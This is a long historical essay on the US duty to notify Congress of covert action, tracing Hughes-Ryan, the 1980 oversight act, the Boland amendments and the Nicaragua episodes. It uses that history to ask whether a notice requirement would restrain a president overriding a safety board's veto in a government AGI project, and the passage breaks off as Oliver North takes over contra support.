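# Congressional notice of covert action, its evasion in Iran-Contra, and what it implies for overriding an AGI safety veto

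## Covert action, presidential findings and the duty to tell Congress

United States law lets the president order covert action, meaning secret operations abroad, without Congress's permission, but since 1974 it has required him to tell Congress about it. That requirement has a long record, and it failed badly in the 1980s in the Iran-Contra affair. The record bears on a question about advanced AI. Suppose the government runs its own project to build very powerful AI systems, and a safety body inside the project refuses to let the engineers train or use one of them. If the president may overrule the refusal as long as he tells Congress, how much does the duty to tell restrain him?

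Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works through a scenario of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and in a *government AGI project* the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. She proposes a Board of civilian technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to permit or forbid training a large model at a new scale of computing power, and certain uses of a model inside the project. This is a *safety veto*, the power of a safety body to stop the training or use of an AI system. The president could order a halt alone, but the Board would have the final say on whether training resumes after a pause. An *override*, which her design does not include, would be a decision by the president or his delegate to proceed despite the safety body's refusal.

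### What counts as covert action

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the United States intends its role to stay hidden or unacknowledged. Secretly funding a foreign political party or arming rebels would qualify.

Spying mostly falls outside the definition of covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) distinguishes the two by what the operators conceal. A clandestine operation, such as copying a document, is meant to go unnoticed, whereas a covert action, such as sabotaging a bridge, will be noticed but is meant to leave no proof of who paid for it. Collecting intelligence secretly needs no special presidential authorization, though the agencies may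 still have to report it.

The statutory definition of covert action also excludes "traditional military activities", a phrase Congress left undefined. In practice it means operations under a military commander, connected with current or expected fighting, where the American role in the overall campaign is public or soon will be. A single raid within such a campaign can still be entirely secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) says the Pentagon typically reports sensitive operations of this kind to the defense committees without prior notice, whereas covert action must generally be reported to the intelligence committees beforehand. Similar operations can therefore be reported to different members at different times, depending on how they are labeled. Members of Congress have complained that the military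 overuses one such label, "operational preparation of the environment", and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees. A duty to report overrides of a safety veto will raise the same difficulty, because someone in the executive branch has to decide whether a decision counts as an override and may prefer that it not count.

### Before 1974: keeping the president's name out of it

For its first quarter-century, American covert action was treated as a matter for the executive branch alone, the opposite of today's principle. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, gave no specific authority for covert operations. That authority came in December 1947 from a directive of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials. The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* traces the principle of exclusive executive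 control to this directive. The CIA got the job partly because it controlled funds it could spend with little risk of exposure in Washington. A second directive, in June 1948, told the agency to plan operations so that, if they were discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them."

This is the origin of plausible deniability, which was meant to protect the country from the diplomatic consequences of exposure. A Senate select committee under Frank Church, which investigated in 1975, found that officials had come to use the doctrine to mask the decisions of the president and his senior staff. Subordinates told their superiors too little, so that the superiors could honestly deny knowledge, and people discussed sensitive operations in euphemisms. The interagency group that approved covert actions served as a "circuit breaker" that kept the subject out of the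 Oval Office.

The case of Patrice Lumumba, who was briefly premier of the newly independent Congo, best shows how this affected responsibility. President Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Lumumba at an NSC meeting on August 18, 1960. The following week the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, cabled his officer in the Congo that "in high quarters" Lumumba's removal was an urgent objective, and the CIA later sent poison. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba some months later, and the committee saw no evidence of American involvement in the killing. One NSC staff member who was at the meeting believed he had heard Eisenhower order an assassination, but other administration officials gave testimony to the contrary, and the minutes were vague. The committee thought it likely that Dulles took Eisenhower's words as authorization. After hearing more than 75 witnesses on this and four other cases, however,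 it could neither conclude that any president had authorized the plots nor rule it out.

The approval group was a real check on some operations. It amended CIA proposals and occasionally turned them down over the director's protests. The State Department counts 163 covert actions that the group approved under Kennedy and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. But the Church Committee estimated that only 14 percent of the several thousand projects since 1961 had come before the group individually. The rest were mostly cheap and low in risk, but some expensive or risky operations also bypassed the group. CIA officers chose not to tell it about their plot to have gangsters kill Fidel Castro. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to promote a coup in Chile and to leave the group out of it. The Chile episode is uncomfortably close to the AGI case, because the president used an order to his own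 subordinate to get around a body whose job was to review such operations and sometimes refuse them.

Congress heard what the executive branch chose to tell it. When Eisenhower authorized the CIA to organize the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, no law required him to inform anyone in Congress. A CIA paper on the agency's dealings with Congress describes directors mentioning large projects to senior committee members, as a courtesy, at about the time the projects began. Many of those members liked this arrangement. The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability* quotes Senator John Stennis, one of the few with access, as saying that if you wanted an intelligence agency you had to "shut your eyes some and take what is coming".

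Ignorance was only part of the trouble, though. A CIA book review on the same period reports that the oversight committees supported the agency's exponential growth between 1949 and 1953 and knew where almost two-thirds of its resources and people were going. The members had been told this informally.

### The finding

Congress had already changed the rule before the Church Committee reported. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of December 1974 barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action until the president had found the operation important to national security. Lawyers call this determination a *finding*. Its purpose is to record that the president made the decision, so that nobody has to reconstruct from old minutes and cables what the president may have hinted at.

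The version now in force dates from 1991, with later amendments. The president must determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. He must do so in writing, or in an emergency turn a record of his decision into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding has to name every agency that will take a significant part, and state whether he expects outsiders beyond the government's control to fund the operation or help carry it out. It cannot approve something that has already happened, and it cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or of any statute. (Several of these conditions read oddly until one knows what officials did in 1985.)

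A separate provision of the U.S. Code forbids any agency to spend money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. This makes the finding a *condition precedent*, a step that officials must complete before they can lawfully proceed. The president must also report the finding to Congress, normally before the operation starts, but the general ban on spending lifts when he signs it, whether or not he has reported it. The CIA's Reserve for Contingencies is an exception, because the director must notify the committees before the agency draws on it. Congress can therefore make spending depend on notice, but for covert action in general it has made spending depend only on the signed finding.

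### Notice, and what members can do with it

*Notice* means telling designated members of Congress about an action, without giving them the power to approve or forbid it. *Consultation* means the president must seek members' views before he decides, though he can ignore them. Under a *consent* rule, the action can't go ahead until Congress, or one chamber, votes for it, as when the Senate confirms a judge. Under a *veto* rule, the action goes ahead unless the veto holder objects.

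The practical difference is in what silence does. If the members concerned are busy, divided or out of town, a consent rule stops the action and a veto lets it through. A notice rule lets it through even if they are all present and all opposed. (By this standard Hastings-Woodhouse's Board has something stronger than a veto at her main checkpoints, because a model moves to the next stage only after a supermajority votes yes. "Safety veto" covers both arrangements in what follows.)

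The president must notify Congress of covert action, usually through the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may confine a finding to the *Gang of Eight*, which consists of the four party leaders of the two chambers and the senior member of each party on each committee. The law also allows for cases in which the president gives no *prior notice* and informs the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that caused much trouble. The Congressional Research Service (2019) states that none of these members has authority to approve or disapprove the operation.

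Members can still respond, most easily by objecting in private or asking for changes. The president need not listen, but according to the same analysis, Congress has influenced presidents' decisions. The intelligence committees can also question officials behind closed doors and demand documents, including the legal basis for the operation, subject to a proviso about protecting sensitive sources. The questioning is useful only to the extent that officials answer truthfully.

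Congress has a stronger check in its control of funding, because an intelligence agency may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied it. But denying funds takes legislation, as does prohibiting the operation outright. The president can veto the bill, and the members who know about the operation have to win over hundreds of colleagues who don't, often without being able to explain why. This is slow and hard, but Congress did cut off funds for covert action in Nicaragua in the 1980s.

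Finally, a member can go public. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but their chamber can still punish them, and a member who leaks to a reporter has much weaker legal protection. Members who go public can also expect to be blamed for whatever goes wrong once the operation is exposed. A president deciding whom to brief can count on most members to recognize these risks.

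### How telling can restrain

All of that concerns what happens after Congress learns of an action, which can be called restraint by reaction. It works only if the news is accurate and arrives while the action can still be stopped, and if enough members want to stop it. The early 1950s suggest that too few members may want to.

The notice requirement can also restrain officials before Congress is notified. An official who knows that members of the other party will read the plan, with the president's signature on it, may cut the worst parts or drop it altogether because he expects that they might act against it. This effect could well be larger than any restraint that follows notice, but it is hard to measure because a plan abandoned in the West Wing leaves no finding to count.

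Some indirect evidence comes from the way presidents behave. Members have tried to require notice before every covert action, or within 48 hours in an emergency, and the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* records that presidents resisted. They would hardly have bothered if notice cost them nothing. (It isn't conclusive. A president might sincerely fear leaks, or believe that the Constitution leaves the timing to him.)

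But an official who dreads Congress's reaction can also hide the plan. The more he expects members to object, the more he gains by not telling them, so the expectation that makes notice a restraint also gives him a reason to evade it. Whether he gives notice depends on how likely he is to get caught hiding the plan and what would happen to him if he were.

The Iran-Contra affair is the best-documented case of an administration successfully evading its duty to tell Congress about covert action. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, largely in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. The president signed a finding on January 17, 1986 for what the Congressional Research Service (2006) describes as a secret transfer of missiles, but he did not report it to Congress. Meanwhile, despite a congressional ban on military aid, NSC staff kept supplying the contras,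 rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, through a private network of companies and bank accounts known as the Enterprise. Officials gave members of Congress false answers about this network, and the staff diverted some of the Iran money to the contras. The president had still not notified Congress when press reports exposed the arms sales in November 1986. Investigations, prosecutions and pardons followed. The majority of the congressional investigators, quoted in Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, blamed "the failure of individuals to observe the law" and found nothing wrong with the law itself.

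## The 1974 and 1980 notification laws

The first law requiring the president to report covert action grew out of the secret American campaign against Salvador Allende, the socialist who won Chile's presidency in 1970 and died in a military coup three years later. CIA director William Colby described the agency's role to a House Armed Services subcommittee in a closed session, and newspapers reported his testimony in September 1974. The disclosure came at a bad time for the CIA because, as Conner recounts, the country was just emerging from Watergate and there were persistent allegations that the agency had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War.

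On October 1 Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa proposed an amendment to the U.S. Senate's *S. 3394* (1974), that year's foreign aid bill. He wanted to forbid the CIA "or any other agency" to spend money on covert action unless the president found the particular operation "vital to the defense of the United States" and sent a detailed description of it to the committees that oversaw intelligence. Representative Leo Ryan of California sponsored a House version that covered only foreign aid money and only the CIA, but it named the foreign affairs committees of both chambers among those the president had to tell.

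Negotiators from the two chambers merged the versions in December. An extract from their report, in the files of the CIA (1974), shows that the Senate had by then softened Hughes's test to "important to the national security" but still covered every agency. The final text combined the Senate's clause on money, which covered all appropriated funds, with the House's clause on agencies, which covered only the CIA. The negotiators chose the CIA-only limit deliberately, since they had seen the Senate's broader wording and dropped it.

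### What Hughes-Ryan required

The amendment became law on December 30, 1974. *Public Law 93-559* (1974) barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert operation "unless and until" the president had made a finding and reported the operation's "description and scope" to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

Read literally, the 1974 law required both steps before the CIA spent anything. But a report due before any spending already has a deadline, so the words "in a timely fashion" would add nothing. In practice, neither branch read the law that way. When Congress proposed a rule of prior notice in 1980, CIA director Stansfield Turner asked it to keep the "timely" standard instead, and the senators who wrote the new bill agreed that prior notice would be a change. For six years, then, the reporting requirement restricted spending much less than its wording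 suggests.

The amendment had other gaps. An operation run by the Pentagon or the White House staff needed no finding, because the ban applied only to spending "by or on behalf of" the CIA. The ban also did not cover money that Congress had not appropriated, such as a gift from a foreign government. The president did not have to put his finding in writing, so even a nod could arguably count as one. The section did not apply during military operations under a declaration of war or under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat without such a declaration.

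### Six committees, then eight

The White House disliked the amendment mainly because so many people would have to be told about covert operations. In a warning filed with Richard Kennedy's *Signing Statement for the Foreign Aid Authorization Bill* (1974), a National Security Council staff memo, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told President Ford that he would have to report covert operations to six committees: Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber, Senate Foreign Relations, and House Foreign Affairs. Colby wrote to Ford separately that splitting oversight among so many committees would build pressure to inform even more people.

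Colby cited the leak of his own Chile testimony as proof of the danger. He blamed a House rule that let every member read any committee's records, and he complained that the amendment did not limit access to what the president reported. The complaint was fair, but the leak is weak evidence against telling six committees, because Colby had given the testimony to one subcommittee, under the informal arrangements that preceded Hughes-Ryan. The open records caused the problem, and a duty to tell only one committee would have had the same flaw.

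The list of committees notified of covert action grew when the Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, because both were added and none was removed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980) puts the total at "as many as eight" in one passage and says in another that seven committees were then receiving reports. Once the two new committees existed, the obvious request for the executive branch to make was to report only to them. Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, recalled in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on H.R. 1013 and Other Proposals* (1987) that the president had wanted a single repository for this kind of information.

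Congress could therefore offer a shorter list of committees to be notified in exchange for prior notice. Senator Walter Huddleston introduced a bill in February 1980 that would have cut the list to the two intelligence committees but required notice to them before an operation began. The Carter administration wanted the shorter list without the prior notice requirement.

### Two operations in Tehran

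While they were negotiating, President Carter kept two operations from Congress. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Six Americans who escaped capture hid in the homes of Canadian diplomats, and in January 1980 the CIA got them out of the country. In April a military force set out to rescue the hostages still in the embassy. Several helicopters broke down, and the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, another helicopter collided with a refueling plane.

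Carter gave the intelligence committees no prior notice of either operation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, he feared disclosure, and Turner briefed the committees only afterward. Most members said they understood.

Carter's silence probably did not break the law as both branches then understood it. Hughes-Ryan required only a timely report and set no deadline. The rescue attempt was also a military operation, arguably covered by the exception for operations under the War Powers Resolution.

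Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was less forgiving than his colleagues. He thought the decision showed that the executive branch distrusted the committees, and he suggested that a future president with the same worry could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". On May 6, less than two weeks after the rescue failed, the committee adopted language from Senator Daniel Inouye that let the president limit prior notice to eight congressional leaders. This is the origin of the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service says only that sentiments like Bayh's "appear to have contributed" to the provision, but the dates make the connection very likely.

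Inouye's provision dealt with one reason for withholding notice, the fear of leaks. Colby, by then retired, had given the committee another, lack of time. He imagined a cable arriving in the middle of the night with a very important opportunity and three hours to answer it. He said it would be a mistake to lose the opportunity because nobody could reach the committee. Telling eight people instead of two committees helps a president who is worried about secrecy, but it helps much less when there are only a few hours to reach them at night, so the committee also kept a provision for notice afterwards. But it never confined that provision to cases like Colby's, so a president who had plenty of time and simply didn't want to tell anyone could try to use it too.

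### Section 501, clause by clause

Huddleston's bill was a full legal charter for the intelligence agencies, much broader than a rule about notice, and the committee had held 22 days of hearings on it and an earlier version. In early May 1980 the committee kept only the part on congressional oversight. That part became section 501 of the National Security Act when Carter signed the U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) on October 14.

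The section opens by requiring officials to carry out the duties in subsection (a) only "to the extent consistent with all applicable authorities and duties", including those the Constitution gives to each branch. The executive branch argued that this might allow a president to withhold prior notice on his own constitutional authority. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence didn't accept this argument, but didn't rule it out in the bill either. It called the overlap between the branches a "gray area" for which it was not prescribing "hard and fast requirements". The two chambers' negotiators went a little further toward the president in their joint statement, printed in the House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980). They wrote that the statute would not preclude an assertion of constitutional authority "to take actions to defend the nation",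 and that it did not limit Congress's power of inquiry.

A second reservation requires "due regard" for protecting classified information from unauthorized disclosure. House negotiators saw that an agency might exploit this by treating disclosure to the committees as itself unauthorized, so they added subsection (e), under which nothing in the act authorizes withholding information from the committees on that ground. The Senate had similarly written in its report that the bill created no statutory right to withhold anything Congress had subpoenaed.

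After the reservations comes the main duty. The Director of Central Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence must keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The phrase comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which a joint committee of Congress oversaw the government's nuclear program. The senators thought it had served that committee well for more than thirty years, and explained that officials had to volunteer information as well as answer requests. The duty also covered activities carried out by, for or on behalf of "any department, agency, or entity of the United States", so that notice no longer depended on whether the CIA was running the operation. (An official had to report only on activities under his own responsibility, though, and subject to procedures the president would set.)

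This duty includes "any significant anticipated intelligence activity". The main rule doesn't contain the word "prior", so the requirement of prior notice comes from the word "anticipated". The committee wrote in its report that an activity was significant if it had policy implications, for instance because it was very expensive or could affect relations with another country. Day-to-day work under existing policies did not count. A separate sentence in the amended Hughes-Ryan provision automatically classed every CIA covert operation as significant. The committee said it intended to apply the same rule to other agencies, and left the two branches to work out the boundary together. The senators wanted the committees to be told at the time of the finding, "forthwith, without delay".

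Two exceptions follow in the same sentence. Clause (A) provides that the duty to inform does not make the committees' approval a condition precedent to starting an activity. Its wording comes from the 1976 debate over creating the Senate committee, when Senator Howard Baker wanted it to be "absolutely clear" that the members were asking for prior consultation and not prior consent. The executive branch had good reason to want this in a statute, because without it a committee that objected to an operation might have claimed that the president could not go ahead.

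Under clause (B), which came from Inouye, notice goes only to the eight leaders if the president determines that limiting prior notice is "essential" to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The clause doesn't specify when the rest of the committees find out. Huddleston told the Senate that the eight would decide when, under procedures the committees would write. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. It reported congressional participants as saying that the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures did exist.

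Subsection (a) also gives the committees a right to any information they request for their work. The senators expected to use this right sparingly, and gave the example of an ally with a source in the cabinet of an imaginary country, Ruritania. If the ally would share the source's intelligence only on condition that nobody but the president and the CIA director learned how it was obtained, the committees would not ask. If the intelligence later turned out to be a Ruritanian fabrication that had harmed the United States, they would have every right to the source's name. Agency heads must also report illegal activities and significant failures, again "in a timely fashion", along with any steps they have taken to correct them. This duty is a lot to ask, since the official who has to report an illegal activity may well have ordered it.

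Subsection (b) deals with operations for which the president gave no prior notice. He must "fully inform" both committees in a timely fashion and state his reasons for not telling them earlier. The committee wanted the reasons so that it could judge whether they were valid and whether to change the law. It also said that the opening reservations qualify the duties in subsection (a) but "expressly" do not qualify those in (b). On this reading, a president might have a constitutional argument for starting an operation without notice, but the statute still required him to tell the committees afterwards, without exception. The statute did not say how long afterwards, and the two branches fought over that in 1986 and 1987.

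Speaker Wright testified in 1987 that Congress had meant "a couple days, not months". He also said Congress had never contemplated an operation that nobody in Congress knew about in advance, because clause (B) lets the president limit prior notice but does not mention withholding it entirely. The first claim is plausible, though he made it after the secret Iran arms sales became public, and neither the 1980 text nor the committee's report specifies a number of days. The second claim does not fit the 1980 record. Subsection (b) applies to operations "for which prior notice was not given", and the Senate committee described an understanding with the executive branch that such cases could occur in "rare extraordinary circumstances". Matthew McHugh, who chaired the hearing, also read the act as recognizing that the president might sometimes give prior notice to no one.

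The remaining subsections require each chamber to adopt rules for protecting the secrets it receives, and each committee to alert its chamber, or another committee, to matters that need attention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's leaders requested the second requirement, presumably because their committee was about to stop receiving reports directly.

The Senate already had rules of this kind, which gave its intelligence committee a lawful way to make a secret public. The committee could vote to disclose classified information and notify the president. If he objected personally and in writing within five days, the committee could refer the question to the full Senate, which would debate it in closed session and then vote. This is safer than leaking for a member who thinks the public should know, but it needs a majority at each stage and doesn't help if the president never told the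 committee.

### The spending ban loses half its conditions

The 1980 act stopped making CIA spending conditional on the report to Congress, a change that drew little comment but may have mattered as much as any of the new clauses. Hughes-Ryan had made both the finding and the report conditions of spending. The new law kept only the finding as a condition and moved the duty to report to section 501, which set no penalty for an official who failed to report.

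The old link between money and reporting had been loose, since everyone read "timely" as permitting a report after the CIA had started spending. The committee noted in its report that Congress "has the power to attach the condition of prior notice to expenditure of funds", but it didn't use that power for covert action.

Section 103 of the same act contains such a condition. An agency could not spend more on a program than the amount in the classified budget schedule unless the Director of Central Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense notified the committees at least fifteen days beforehand. The section has no reservation for constitutional authorities. The notice rule for exceeding a listed program's budget was therefore stricter than the rule for covert action.

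The 1980 law did not change the 1974 requirement for a finding. It still applied only to the CIA, and the finding did not have to be in writing. Operations by other agencies now required notice to Congress but no finding, so there might be no record of a presidential decision for Congress to read.

### What each side thought it had secured

The executive branch got most of what it asked for in the negotiations. It now reported to two committees instead of seven or eight. The statute said that the committees could not veto an operation, allowed the executive to notify only eight people, and acknowledged operations without prior notice. The executive also kept its constitutional argument, since the joint statement said that neither branch was giving up any powers. In return, it accepted prior notice as the normal practice for all covert action, whichever agency ran it, and lost the old exception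 for operations under the War Powers Resolution.

The committee believed that the law codified a relationship that already worked. It reported that over the previous four years the two branches had dealt with each other "without confrontation", and that it had never needed a subpoena to get information. Turner himself had testified that the committees' reviews of findings had influenced how the CIA carried out its operations, and that this was "absolutely" beneficial. If such cooperation was the norm, a few vague phrases in the law did little harm. The negotiators expected the branches to resolve any differences through "comity" (the courtesy one branch of government owes another) "and mutual understanding".

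The committee had evidence for this optimism but relied on it too heavily. An administration that wants to cooperate will do so under almost any wording, so the committee could learn little from four good years about whether the wording would constrain an uncooperative one. Both Tehran operations also took place during those four years, and they showed that even a cooperative president would stay silent when the stakes were high enough.

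The Carter administration formally endorsed the committee's report along with the bill, which lends weight to the report's explanations of what the words meant. But those explanations were not in the statute, and Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan three weeks after signing it. Reagan's administration inherited the statute, with its reservation and its undefined "timely", but had not been a party to the understandings behind it.

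Congress replaced both provisions in 1991. Until then, the rules for reporting covert action were as follows.

| Rule | Who had to report | To whom | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes-Ryan, 1974 (CIA operations only) | The president | The "appropriate" committees, six at first and later as many as eight | "In a timely fashion", with no deadline | A description of the operation and its scope, not necessarily in writing |
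| Section 501, 1980: ordinary cases | The Director of Central Intelligence and agency heads | The two intelligence committees | Before the operation; the Senate committee expected notice at the time of the finding | No set form, but enough to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" |
| Section 501, 1980: extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests | The same officials, once the president had determined that limiting notice was essential | The Gang of Eight | Before the operation | No set form |
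| Section 501, 1980: no prior notice given | The president | The two intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion", with no deadline | Full information and a statement of reasons, not necessarily in writing |

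## Nicaragua, 1981 to 1986: late notice, a ban on aid, and false answers

The Reagan administration's first long dispute with Congress under the 1980 law concerned Nicaragua, where the left-wing Sandinistas had overthrown the dictator Anastasio Somoza. In December 1981 President Reagan signed a finding that authorized covert paramilitary action against the Sandinista government, and the CIA began to support the contra rebels. The congressional committees that investigated the Iran-Contra affair later reconstructed these events in their report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

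The administration told Congress that it didn't intend to overthrow the Sandinistas and only wanted to keep communism from spreading to El Salvador, where it accused the Sandinistas of arming rebels. It probably didn't bypass Congress when it started the program, although the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* claims it did. MERIP's *Cover Up and Blowback* (1988), which is hostile to the policy, reports that the finding directed the CIA to work "primarily through non-Americans", and that Congress knew and approved when Argentina's military government sent trainers. The intelligence committees also let the CIA draw on its contingency reserve to support the rebels fighting the Sandinistas.

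So Congress knew about the program, but the stated purpose was hard to believe, because the contras said openly that they were fighting to overthrow Nicaragua's government.

### Stretching the 1981 finding

In April 1982 Eden Pastora, a former Sandinista hero, declared war on his old comrades and insisted on fighting in the south of Nicaragua. Arming him would do little to intercept weapons bound for El Salvador, which lies in the other direction. Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy to CIA director William Casey, objected that the finding didn't authorize arming Pastora. Donald Gregg, who handled covert action on the NSC staff, agreed and drafted a new finding in July.

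John Poindexter, then a military adviser at the White House, wrote that he didn't see the need for a new finding "since the earlier Finding covers it". Reagan never approved Gregg's draft. Inman retired, and the CIA supported Pastora under the earlier finding.

The whole argument took place inside the executive branch, so the officials who wanted to expand the operation also decided whether the change was large enough to need a new finding.

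### Congress uses its control of the money

By the fall of 1982 the press was reporting a growing American role in Nicaragua. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, proposed an amendment to the defense spending bill that banned using CIA money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The House passed it 411 to 0. This was the first of the *Boland amendments*, a series of restrictions on aid to the contras.

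The vote was unanimous partly because the amendment only banned support for a purpose that the administration already denied having. The CIA could keep supporting the contras as long as officials said they wanted to stop arms shipments. In January 1983 Senator Patrick Leahy went to Central America with staff of the Senate intelligence committee and found the program "growing beyond that which the Committee had initially understood to be its parameters". In July the House voted 228 to 195 to bar the aid altogether.

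*Iran-Contra Affair* recounts that the Senate committee instead refused to vote more money until the president signed a new finding stating his goals. Casey brought the committee a draft in August and discussed it informally with its chairman, Barry Goldwater, and other senators. Congress would not accept a finding that let US citizens conduct paramilitary operations, so the administration promised to limit that work to foreigners. As Casey explained to Reagan, the revised version "no longer lets us engage in PM", meaning paramilitary operations. Reagan signed it on September 19, officials briefed both committees the next day, and soon afterward the Senate committee voted for the aid.

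This is a good example of a committee changing a covert action before it went ahead. The senators got their way because they could refuse to fund it. They also had time to bargain, since the program was already running and its funds were up for renewal.

The bargain was flawed because it let officials defend almost any attack as pressure to negotiate. The new finding justified the aid as a way to press the Sandinistas into a regional treaty that had to include free elections. Reagan believed the Sandinistas would lose such elections, so presumably they would agree only if they faced military defeat, even though Congress had ruled out military victory as the aim.

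The administration was also preparing for a refusal from Congress. In July 1983 the CIA asked the Defense Department for $28 million worth of free equipment, which it could store and pass to the contras without counting the cost against any limit Congress set. The Pentagon's general counsel stopped this evasion before the committees needed to act, concluding that the free transfer would break a law on payments between agencies. The CIA got three surplus Cessnas for free and a few other items at cost.

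In December the House and Senate compromised on $24 million for the contras, which Congress and the administration both knew would not last the fiscal year. Congress also barred the CIA from adding to that sum from its reserves.

### The harbor mining

The administration decided to spend the money fast. An interagency group wrote that, with further funding in doubt, the aim should be "to bring the Nicaragua situation to a head in 1984", and Reagan and his advisers agreed on January 6. The next day the operation's crews placed three magnetic mines in Sandino harbor, and laid more at Corinto on February 29. According to the Levin Center, the mines damaged nine vessels, killed two people and injured fifteen.

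Congress learned of the CIA's part in the mining from the press. Goldwater, a Republican whose committee had voted for the aid, wrote to Casey that the president was asking senators to back his foreign policy "when we don't know what the hell he is doing". He called the mining an act of war and accused the administration of deceiving his members while asking them to vote for more contra aid.

Casey and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, at first insisted that they had given Congress full and detailed disclosure. The investigating committees later described the notice as inadequate rather than absent. An official can mention an operation so briefly that members don't grasp it and still claim to have told them, and a duty to keep them "fully" informed does not specify how much he has to say.

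The lack of detail mattered because the mining contradicted what the committees had heard in September. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2019) write in *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* that CIA officers led the attacks on the harbors, although the finding had indicated that no Americans would be involved. A member who remembered the September briefing had good reason to assume that nothing like this was happening.

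On April 26 Casey apologized "profoundly" and conceded that the disclosure had been inadequate. The apology didn't save the request for another $21 million, which the House Speaker, Tip O'Neill, declared "dead".

### The agreements with Casey

Goldwater wanted a more definite promise than the statute's. On June 6, 1984, he and Casey signed an accord listing changes to an operation that would require new notice, even if the committee already knew about it. The CIA would give notice "as soon as practicable and prior to implementation of the actual activity". It would also set up procedures for supplying the information and would periodically review current operations with the committee.

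The accord addressed the faults that the Pastora and mining episodes had exposed. It covered changes to existing operations as well as new ones, and it used the word "prior", which the main rule in the 1980 law had left out. But it was an agreement between one committee and the CIA, and the president's staff had not signed it.

In January 1985 Reagan issued a directive to the executive branch that, as written, controlled covert action more tightly than the statute did. It required a written finding for every covert action and periodic reviews of operations, which the CIA would normally carry out. It also acknowledged the duty to notify Congress.

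In June 1986 the committee reviewed the accord with Casey. The new chairman, David Durenberger, and his vice chairman, Leahy, agreed with Casey that the system seemed to be working well. They added a provision that notices would mention any "substantial nonroutine support".

By then Reagan had signed findings on the Iran arms sales and kept them from Congress, and NSC staff had been supplying the contras for about two years. *Report on the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) contrasts the agreements' "new spirit of frankness and cooperation" with the complete withholding of both operations. Durenberger and Leahy had misjudged the system, but it's hard to see how they could have judged it correctly, since they could assess only the notices they received and the failure was that nobody had sent notices of these operations.

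### The Boland amendments

Congress changed the rules on contra aid repeatedly between 1982 and 1986. Bruemmer and Silverberg, in *The Impact of the Iran-Contra Matter on Congressional Oversight of the CIA*, count seven pieces of legislation in about five years. Their list and a White House memo, *Boland Amendment Provisions*, give this sequence:

| In force | What Congress allowed or banned |
|---|---|
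| December 1982 to December 1983 | The CIA and the Defense Department could not spend money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government or to provoke a war between Nicaragua and Honduras. |
| December 1983 to October 1984 | The government could spend up to $24 million on military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua. |
| October 1984 to December 1985 | The CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity involved in intelligence activities" could spend nothing that would support such operations, directly or indirectly. |
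| August 1985 to March 1986 | The State Department could provide $27 million in humanitarian aid. The government could also exchange information with the contras. |
| December 1985 to October 1986 | The CIA could give the contras advice, intelligence and communications training, but could not help plan or carry out military operations. |
| From October 1986 | The government could give the contras $100 million, of which $30 million was for humanitarian aid only. |

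The third entry, the full cutoff, is what people usually mean by "the Boland amendment". A stopgap spending law imposed it on October 3, 1984, and Reagan signed the longer version on October 12. The cutoff closed the loophole in the 1982 amendment by banning any spending that had the *effect* of supporting the war, so officials could no longer rely on denying that this was their purpose.

The shifting rules gave officials an excuse that they had not known what was legal. Bruemmer and Silverberg weaken that excuse, at least for the CIA. They found that its headquarters had given generally clear guidance, often stricter than the statutes required. Two CIA field managers helped the contra supply effort anyway. (Both authors were CIA lawyers, and the agency had a stake in showing that its headquarters had behaved well.)

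The ban is the main example of Congress stopping a covert action after learning about it, but formal notice was only part of the reason Congress succeeded. Press reports set off the debate in 1982, and the mining became a scandal when newspapers reported it. The briefings helped members compare the administration's account with what was happening, as Leahy did. But members could debate the contra war in public because it was so widely known. If it had stayed secret, Boland would have found it much harder to get the votes.

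### The NSC staff takes over

McFarlane had started looking for other money before the full ban passed. Reagan told the NSC staff to keep the contras together "body and soul", and McFarlane gave the job to Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a Marine on the staff.

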